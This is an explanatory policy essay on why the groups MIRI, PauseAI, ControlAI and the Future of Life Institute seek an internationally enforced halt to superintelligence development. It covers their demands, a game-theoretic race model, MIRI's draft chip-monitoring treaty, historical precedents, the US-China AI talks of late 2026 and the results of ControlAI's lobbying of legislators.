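# Why groups that want AI development halted rely on public pressure and treaties

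## Four groups that want AI development halted

A few AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several of these companies hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. No one has shown how to make such a system reliably pursue what its makers intend, a problem known as alignment. Some researchers and campaigners think a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, and they want governments to stop companies from building one.

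The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) all want some form of halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable general-purpose AI. They variously call it a pause, a ban or a prohibition. They make their case mainly to voters, legislators and governments, even though AI companies decide which models to train.

### What each group asks for

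MIRI is the oldest of the four. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The nonprofit is now based in Berkeley, California. MIRI says it first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It then spent most of two decades on alignment research. In 2023 it turned to policy and publicity because it had lost hope that the research would succeed in time. It now wants to "stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem.

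The policy objective in MIRI's 2024 strategy is to raise the probability that the major governments reach "some international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI". The halt would last until human understanding of these systems had changed drastically and developers could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if policymakers later decide they must. MIRI does not object to the technology itself, and says in a footnote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

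PauseAI is much younger. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 on an online chat server, and it has grown into a federation with national groups in more than fifteen countries, thousands of supporters and a small paid team under its chief executive, Maxime Fournes. These details come from da Rui and Fournes's mid-2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which probably presents the group's growth favourably. National groups run most of their own affairs under a brand licence that the global organisation can revoke. Despite its name, PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership and approach, and neither group's positions necessarily represent the other's.

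PauseAI publicly demands a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. According to its *Theory of Change*, the pause should last until people know how to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) safely and under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) also proposed that nobody train a general system without guaranteeing its safety if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is one its makers expect to outperform GPT-4. An international agency resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal. The leading companies long ago surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the proposal, taken literally,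 would now forbid work on every leading model.

PauseAI has changed its position on unilateral pauses. In 2024 it held that individual countries, above all the United States, should pause immediately, though it doubted that any would keep to a pause for long while others continued. By 2026 da Rui and Fournes describe the demand as a treaty and "never a unilateral pause". They say the pause is a means of preventing catastrophe and that they would support a better one if it emerged, but they think a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies.

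ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, concentrates on legislators. It works in the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, and Fortune (2026) also lists Germany. It is small, with nine names on an undated staff list in its *About Us*. In Britain it is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits, and in the United States it is a 501(c)(4). US tax law lets a 501(c)(4) lobby without limit in pursuit of its mission, while a 501(c)(3) charity such as MIRI may lobby only within limits. MIRI says its status somewhat restricts its policy work, and that it works closely with organisations that are freer to campaign.

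*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) gives the aim as an international prohibition on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). National laws would come first. ControlAI's campaign plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan* (March 2025), lists several: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on precursors such as AI that automates AI research, a requirement that companies show before running a system that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and a licensing system for advanced development. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* turns these measures into legislation that would also start Britain on negotiating an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Very few of those become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The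 government will not back this one, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

FLI, founded in 2014, is a nonprofit with more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. It works on a wider range of issues than the other three groups, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology, child safety and the legal liability of AI companies. Its demand on superintelligence is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition should stay until scientists broadly agree that companies can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it.

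FLI launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, the day that Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) both appeared. FLI's own website gives other dates. The press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated 27 March 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the Statement under 22 September 2025. AFP counted more than 700 initial signatories, and the Future of Life Institute had 134,015 by October 2026. The signatories are a strikingly mixed group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in AI, signed alongside the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

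The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, says in the press release that it is not a ban, or even a moratorium, "in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. Russell's reading seems hard to reconcile with the text, because the second condition, public buy-in, is not a safety measure. Under that condition, a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it.

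### How far apart the demands are

Suppose a company trains a model next month that is somewhat better than its last one but still well short of superintelligence. MIRI and PauseAI would want to prevent that training run. FLI's Statement does not call for stopping it. ControlAI would want to stop it only if the model had one of the forbidden precursor abilities or the company lacked a licence.

The groups also define superintelligence somewhat differently. FLI defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan refers to systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which is a higher bar. A ban that applied only to such systems would take effect very late, which is presumably one reason ControlAI also wants to outlaw their precursors.

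In practice the demands probably differ less than their wording suggests. Nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a government serious about prohibiting it would have to restrict a good deal of ordinary progress too. Miotti and colleagues accept that a prohibition would at a minimum mean "significantly slowing down improvements in general-purpose AI", with economic and military sacrifices. FLI's press release, however, says that the signatories want controllable tools for health, energy and education and no slowdown of AI development. Someone could sign FLI's Statement while rejecting PauseAI's pause, and many signatories may well do so.

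All the groups will accept a weaker measure than their main demand when one is available. In July 2026, the Office of Congressman Lieu announced that ControlAI and FLI both support a narrower American bill on emergency shutdown. The bill would give the government the technical means and legal authority to deactivate AI systems that pose serious risks. In September 2026, FLI called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. That demand concerns the companies' own conduct, but it still relies on outside pressure.

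### Inside and outside strategies

People who study lobbying distinguish between inside and outside strategies for changing a decision. An inside strategy uses private contact, jobs, board seats, investment or advice, while an outside strategy uses publicity, protest, mass messages and public commitments. A tenant with a broken boiler who phones the landlord and persuades him to fix it is using an inside strategy. If everyone in the building hangs a banner from the window and calls the local newspaper, they are using an outside strategy.

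A group can have access to legislators without having leverage, meaning the ability to change what they do. PauseAI encountered this problem in February 2026, at a conference it held at the European Parliament. According to da Rui and Fournes, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

At least one of the four groups, ControlAI, works mainly through an inside method, private meetings. It reports that it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. It is an outsider to the AI companies but not to parliaments. The other groups do some of this too. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in one of the US Senate's forums on AI in 2023, and PauseAI's German group has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. Da Rui and Fournes class ControlAI and MIRI as "Reformers",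 the social movement strategist Bill Moyer's term for people who work inside institutions.

ControlAI also combines private lobbying and public campaigning in a single meeting. Its staff explain the risk to a legislator in private, then end by asking the legislator to publicly support a campaign statement.

These groups are willing to meet with people and persuade them as well as protest, but it is less clear why they direct so much of that persuasion at legislators and so little at the people who run AI companies. In a dissenting footnote to MIRI's 2024 strategy, Lisa Thiergart wrote that she expected more impact from influencing decision makers at the labs and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

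### Three possible explanations

One explanation is that the groups do not trust AI companies to keep a promise to stop, or do not believe the companies' leaders take the danger seriously enough to make one. Another is that the groups lack access to the companies, or have access but no leverage, so they go to the public, where they can still have an effect. A third is that no company could stop the race alone, because its rivals would carry on. This is a coordination problem, in which each party would prefer that all stop but none gains by stopping alone.

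These explanations can all be partly true, and their relative importance may differ between a 25-year-old research institute and a three-year-old federation of volunteers. Da Rui and Fournes give two of them in the same document. They write that some company leaders stay in the race because they fear a worse outcome if they drop out, which is a coordination problem. They also write that other companies and states are reckless and prepared to gamble with everyone's lives, which is a clear expression of distrust.

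These reasons differ in what would change a group's strategy. If the main reason is distrust, a company with a long record of keeping promises that go against its interests should draw the group back towards private persuasion. If the reason is weakness, a board seat with a deciding vote should have the same effect. Neither would matter much to a group that sees a coordination problem, because even a trustworthy company that took all of its advice would still have competitors.

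## Why a treaty and not a promise from one company

Suppose that two companies lead the field, and that the people who run them are honest and want only to avoid a catastrophe, not to make a profit or come first. Such companies might seem to need no treaty, because either could simply stop.

The hypothetical figures below illustrate how the head of one company might estimate the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured these quantities.

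| | Rival stops | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own company stops | 2% | 20% |
| Own company races | 10% | 15% |

She thinks her own engineers are more careful than her rival's, so she puts the risk at 10% if only her company races and at 20% if only the rival does. If both race, either might finish first, so she puts the risk halfway between, at 15%. Some risk remains even if both stop, because someone else might build a dangerous system.

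If she expects the rival to race, she carries on, because stopping would raise the risk from 15% to 20%. If she expects the rival to stop, she should stop too, because racing alone would raise the risk from 2% to 10%. The head of the other company thinks equally well of his own engineers and reasons the same way. So once both companies are racing, or both have stopped, neither can lower the risk by changing course alone. Both would much prefer a 2% risk, but they can stay at 15% indefinitely even though nobody is greedy or lying.

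Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival stopping. Stopping then carries a risk of 2p + 20(1 − p) per cent, and racing carries a risk of 10p + 15(1 − p) per cent. Stopping is better when p is above 5/13, or about 38%. A sincere promise from the rival would be enough if it raised p above that level.

This gets harder with more companies. Suppose she has ten rivals and thinks that each has an independent 90% chance of stopping, and that a single defector would do as much harm as the rival in the table. She would put the chance that all ten stop at about 35%, so she would race.

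A verified agreement lowers the risk from 15% to 2% for both companies together. Each can see that the other has stopped, so p rises close to 1, and neither has to go first. In principle, one company could achieve the same result by visibly stopping first, since a rival with the same aims would then want to stop as well. But the company cannot be sure that its rival has those aims. If the rival cares about winning, the company that stopped has let it take the lead and, by its own estimate, raised the risk to 20%. So the argument that even honest companies need a treaty depends on their not knowing that they are all honest.

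It also depends on each company believing that it is the safer one. If she thought the risk was only 10% when her rival raced alone, with the other figures unchanged, stopping would lower the risk whatever he did.

The example would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, if she also wanted to win and would accept more than 8 extra percentage points of risk to do so. She would then race even against a rival that had stopped. Verification alone could not fix this, because proof that the other side had stopped would only make cheating more tempting. The agreement would also need penalties large enough to outweigh the benefit of winning. Real companies presumably want both to win and to avoid the risk, which is a reason for a treaty to include enforcement as well as inspection.

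### The race in a formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, works out the mathematics of a similar race. Carl Shulman contributed to the paper while a research fellow at MIRI, so the argument was familiar there a decade before MIRI turned to policy.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses how many safety precautions to take, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and no more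 than a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its level of precautions, s, by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full precautions if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero at full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the risk to zero.

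The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners. This is something of a problem for a treaty that relies on inspection, which can reveal capabilities. But teams in the model can choose only how carefully to race, not whether to stop, so the finding probably has little bearing on an agreement to halt. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

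The model only partly supports the groups' argument. At e = 0, where teams care only about avoiding disaster, every team takes full precautions and endangers no one. In the two-company example, such teams do endanger people, because each thinks the other careless. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest also don't require a government. Teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree among themselves to take more care than they otherwise would.

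### How the groups use the argument

MIRI's fullest statement is a draft treaty with commentary, which its technical governance team published in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that developers who worry about catastrophe are stuck in a "collective action problem". Their example is Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, who has indicated that he takes part in the race because he thinks it would go on without him.

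They apply the same reasoning to countries. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up, likely in a couple of years. On these figures, even a perfectly kept promise from one American company would delay AI development very little, since its American rivals are even closer behind.

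PauseAI says the AI race is a main reason no pause exists yet. The company with the best model can charge far more for it, and the leading country gains strategic power. ControlAI sees national bans as a way to build consensus and pressure for international rules. FLI's one-sentence Statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition, and Scher and colleagues offer their draft as one way to put it into practice.

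Da Rui and Fournes give the most detailed account of PauseAI's version. They divide the people who keep the race going into the unaware, the trapped and the reckless. The unaware, who include most of the public and some companies and governments, do not know about the catastrophic risk, and PauseAI wants to tell them. The trapped are leaders who know about the risk but think the race is inevitable. They are in the same position as the two companies above, and PauseAI wants to show them a way out and have them ready to sign a treaty when their peers do. The reckless will not stop willingly, so the treaty has to bind them.

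A company cannot easily tell from outside whether its rival is trapped or reckless, because either kind of rival would keep racing and may well say that it would rather stop. Da Rui and Fournes also call the belief that nobody can stop the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, and in the two-company example it is one. A company that gives its rival less than a 38% chance of stopping will race, which confirms the rival's doubt that the company would stop.

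### What the treaty would contain

Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China that almost every other country would eventually join. Those two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others. They keep the council small because an agreement that few parties can amend is easier to adapt as the technology changes.

The draft's central rule prohibits any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Companies could keep running the models they already have. The limit is a tenth of the one PauseAI proposes. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24, though neither was the most capable model of 2025. Scher and colleagues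 accept that nobody knows what size of run would be dangerous, and they set the limit low for that reason.

A limit on training is of little use if nobody can check it, so most of the draft is about computer chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which makes it hard to hide. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and watch what people use them for. Governments would find the existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections at short notice, whistleblowers and spying.

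Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If each does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 would take around four years to complete a prohibited run, which suggests that the 16-chip threshold is about right for the upper limit. They would reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about two weeks, so enforcing that limit on small owners would depend on other kinds of evidence.

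Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and the United States would assume the same of China. Their draft lets each country verify the other's compliance independently, at first by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspections. Verification is the part of the treaty that would raise each side's estimate of p.

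The draft also restricts research, which is probably its most controversial part. Better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing, so a limit on computing alone would not fully contain AI capabilities. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, but allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes. Medium-sized training runs would have to use approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be a sign of forbidden research.

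The coalition would first respond to open violations with export controls, diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. The phrase presumably covers sabotage and, at the extreme, military force, since Scher and colleagues compare it to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

The halt would last until superintelligence could be made safe, which might take decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a research field with years of success on alignment problems and a single, globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting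 with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Middle powers and chip makers

Miotti and colleagues expect a prohibition to start with a coalition of countries motivated and powerful enough to bring in the rest, using an expensive mix of rewards and penalties for those that resist. ControlAI gives priority to the G7 because it contains the most powerful countries the group is confident campaigners can influence democratically. Apart from the United States, these are middle powers such as Britain and Canada, where ControlAI already works. With some extra money, it would put at least one person in almost every G20 country.

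This plan can begin now, while MIRI's has to wait for the United States and China. But a coalition without those two countries could ban superintelligence at home and still face nearly all of the risk, because most of the leading companies are outside it. It would have to change American and Chinese policy by example or by pressure, for instance over trade, and the plan is much weaker on this step. Miotti and colleagues think that countries' interests align as long as superintelligence might kill everyone. That is plausible for governments that believe in the danger, but it gives the coalition no leverage over a government that does not.

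PauseAI also describes a route that needs no treaty. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training AI, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would pause, so it wants to lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them. The general argument against relying on one AI company is that its rivals carry on when it stops. That argument doesn't apply to ASML, because no rival can quickly replace it.

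Even if the supply of new chips stopped, those already in data centres could keep running. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding existing chips, because they care about the absolute number outside monitoring, even if new production soon far exceeds it. A pause at ASML would slow the race more than stop it, and would give China a stronger reason to finish building its own chip industry.

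American export controls are a partial test of how well governments can police chips, although their purpose is to win the AI race. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on both. Renting was a gap that new rules could address, so smuggling is a better indication of what inspectors might miss under a treaty. If China had signed the treaty, though, Chinese inspectors would be looking too.

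### The precedents

Campaigners often point to technologies that the world has already given up. PauseAI cites blinding laser weapons and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. FLI's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in AI development, cited human cloning.

Of the three, CFCs are the best model for a treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and richer members later paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply, which is close to the incentives and penalties ControlAI has in mind. The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. But industry could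 sell substitutes for CFCs, while nobody has a substitute for superintelligence. Cheating might also be far more dangerous with AI. If the groups are right, a few years of illegal development might cause human extinction, whereas a few years of illegal CFC production did limited damage to the ozone layer.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it widely, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined. The protocol has no inspection system, and it seems to hold mainly because a laser built to blind soldiers permanently is not very useful, and armies kept the lasers they use to find ranges and guide bombs. AI companies and governments expect superintelligence to be much more useful than a blinding laser.

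There is no global treaty on human cloning. The UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and many countries have their own bans. No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. So a prohibition can apparently last for decades on national law and moral disgust, without a treaty. It is hard to say how much difference the prohibition has made, though, because few people want a cloned child and no country would gain power over another by producing one.

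Nuclear weapons are a closer match to AI in strategic value, and Scher and colleagues draw on nuclear inspections and on American limits on publishing nuclear research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept the number of nuclear states far below what many people feared in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The treaty is still a partial success despite these four exceptions, but the groups believe that even one exception to a treaty on superintelligence could be fatal.

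### Objections and replies

A common objection is that if America stops, China will win. The groups accept this as an argument against the United States pausing alone, and it is largely why they want a treaty. The objection applies more strongly to the treaty itself if China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat.

Scher and colleagues propose to catch cheating through inspections and intelligence work, assuming that a secret project big enough to matter would need thousands of chips. As of mid-2025, they thought neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a treaty. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they would then rely on American and Chinese influence, with sanctions if necessary, to bring in smaller holdouts. This is convincing for small countries, which would struggle to get enough chips if both superpowers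 opposed them, but the plan rests on the hope that the superpowers themselves will agree.

China may be easier to persuade than the United States, because the treaty would end the American lead. But China may not want to stop while it thinks it can still overtake the United States. At a panel described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

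A country might also leave the treaty openly and build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. This is a weakness of the draft, because it lets chips remain in use. If members dismantled their chips and factories, a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and are "optimistic" that strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough.

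More efficient training may be the more serious technical objection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years, and eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough to train a dangerous model. Advances that come without warning are worse. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to about two years of progress at once.

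Their answer is to restrict research and start early. They wrote in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". A year later, on the same trend, the limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 to hold capabilities at the same level. The research ban must therefore work very well, and it is harder to police than the chips because a researcher can develop a new idea in a notebook, without the large amounts of electricity a data centre uses. A small group could probably make some progress unseen, though it would need large amounts of computing to find out whether an idea worked at scale.

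Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would wait for clearer signs of danger before pausing. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a model has them, governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new models, which would be far more invasive.

Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. In the draft's commentary, MIRI replies that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence and so hold unrivalled power. This is a slightly odd argument for MIRI, which thinks hardly anyone is on course to build an aligned superintelligence, so it is perhaps aimed at readers who are more hopeful about alignment. Readers who share MIRI's pessimism would instead be comparing surveillance with extinction.

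The alternative to a treaty that best fits the two-company example is a pact among the companies. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues raised the possibility of agreements between teams. If there were only two companies, a verified pact would do everything a treaty does, probably sooner, and without any government having to believe in the danger.

The main weakness of a pact among companies is that it would not bind those outside it. A pact among American companies would delay development by about six months, if Scher and colleagues are right about the Chinese companies, and any new company with enough money could ignore it. The signatories could inspect one another only by consent, and they could not impose sanctions or stop chips at a border. Competition law might also be a problem, since regulators usually dislike rivals agreeing to hold back a product. The groups also doubt whether companies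 would keep their word. A pact could still give governments a tested method of inspection, and a few months' delay might matter if a treaty were nearly ready.

### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement MIRI considers essential, began formal talks on AI in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first dialogue in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. After Xi Jinping's state visit that month, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet again by November.

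The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading, because Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Chinese government calls the same talks the China-US AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which otherwise match closely. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither statement mentions limits on training.

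Expectations for the next round were higher in Beijing than in Washington. 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides might agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. It also called for other countries to have a say. The American experts who spoke to VOA expected a notification mechanism, not comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

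Before leaving for China in November, Bessent said the two countries aimed to share testing methods and have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to chips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported warm words and a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough. Bessent gave the most specific result in a television interview the next day, when he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).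 He also said in the interview that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The US-China agreement on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could comply with it fully while racing to build superintelligence.

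The talks do resemble the confidence-building stage that Scher and colleagues suggest starting with. An incident channel could persuade each government that the other takes accidents seriously, and common definitions of risk would be useful in a later treaty. But neither side could use them to check whether the other had stopped training larger models, so they would barely change the calculation in the two-company example.

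President Trump has publicly rejected the idea behind the treaty, saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, although he also said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

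## How public pressure is meant to move legislators

A treaty requires willing governments, and neither the American nor the British government supports a ban on superintelligence. The groups are therefore trying to change governments' positions, mostly through voters and legislators.

The groups hope a citizen can affect a government's negotiating position through a series of steps, any of which could fail. In a rough sketch of the process, a nurse in Ohio sees an online advertisement about the risk of extinction from AI and uses a web form to email her representative in Congress. A few hundred other people in the district do the same. An aide notices and agrees to meet a campaigner, and the representative later asks about superintelligence at a hearing. Newspapers cover the hearing, other members take up the issue, and the officials who run foreign policy eventually decide that the country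 should negotiate a ban.

Miotti and colleagues think the officials who negotiate with other countries rarely take a bold position on their own initiative. They respond to what they hear from colleagues, family and the news, and to pressure from elections, polls and parliaments. ControlAI therefore wants awareness to spread throughout society, because officials can ignore a demand from one small faction. It also wants people to know about the risk of extinction in particular, because a ban would be expensive and officials who only vaguely disliked AI would probably settle for something cheaper.

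### The weakest link

ControlAI thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has told legislators about the danger. Most legislators it meets have never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction, and it says one honest conversation is often enough to win their support. It largely blames AI experts, many of whom worry about extinction in private but rarely mention it in public.

PauseAI thinks a legislator can believe all of this and still do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a ControlAI expert giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament. She is more or less convinced, but acting would mean opposing an industry that her own government is courting, and no voter has written to her about it. So she goes back to the issues voters do write about. Their real example is Saskia Bricmont, the MEP who told PauseAI she could not act without public support. On this account, she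 lacks a constituency, meaning an organised body of voters whom politicians can see, count and expect to remember an issue.

Da Rui and Fournes also think politicians are afraid of being wrong alone. Fournes used to work in finance, where a fund manager who loses money keeps his clients only if the whole market lost money too. A visible movement would make it safer for a politician to voice a worry she already has. ControlAI's public list of supporters should have a similar effect, since each new name makes the next lawmaker's decision a little easier.

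ControlAI and PauseAI differ less in practice than in theory. ControlAI buys advertisements and helps voters write to their representatives, and some PauseAI volunteers brief politicians. But if a legislator had been briefed well and had never heard from her voters about AI, ControlAI would expect a fair chance that she takes a public position, while PauseAI would expect her to do very little.

### Briefings and signatures

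In a summary of ControlAI's impact report, Andrea Miotti writes that the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026 (Andrea 2026). By the group's own count, over 110 British lawmakers supported its campaign, including about half of those it had briefed. It also reports that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

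In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. Parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed, and people from ControlAI, MIRI and FLI testified. Members of Congress are harder to meet. Miotti and colleagues say that ControlAI had personally briefed 18 of them, so most of its American meetings must have been with staff. ControlAI later put the total at over 100 briefings of members and staff since mid-2025.

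lgonza and a co-author give a more detailed account of the British campaign. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They acknowledge the conflict of interest. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on the British parliament.

The claim that half of briefed lawmakers sign probably overstates how persuasive the briefings are. Lawmakers who accept an invitation from a campaign about AI are likely to be more receptive than those who ignore it, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of Parliament to sign by meeting every member. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, or 7%, had signed.

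Still, the British figures support ControlAI's diagnosis over PauseAI's, at least for getting signatures. ControlAI's subscribers in Britain sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures. That works out to at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. PauseAI could reply that 10,000 emails is only about 15 per constituency, far short of the organised body of voters it has in mind, and that a signature is much easier to get than a vote.

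### What $50 million a year might buy

In an appeal to donors, Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They say in a note that these probabilities are mostly gut feeling.

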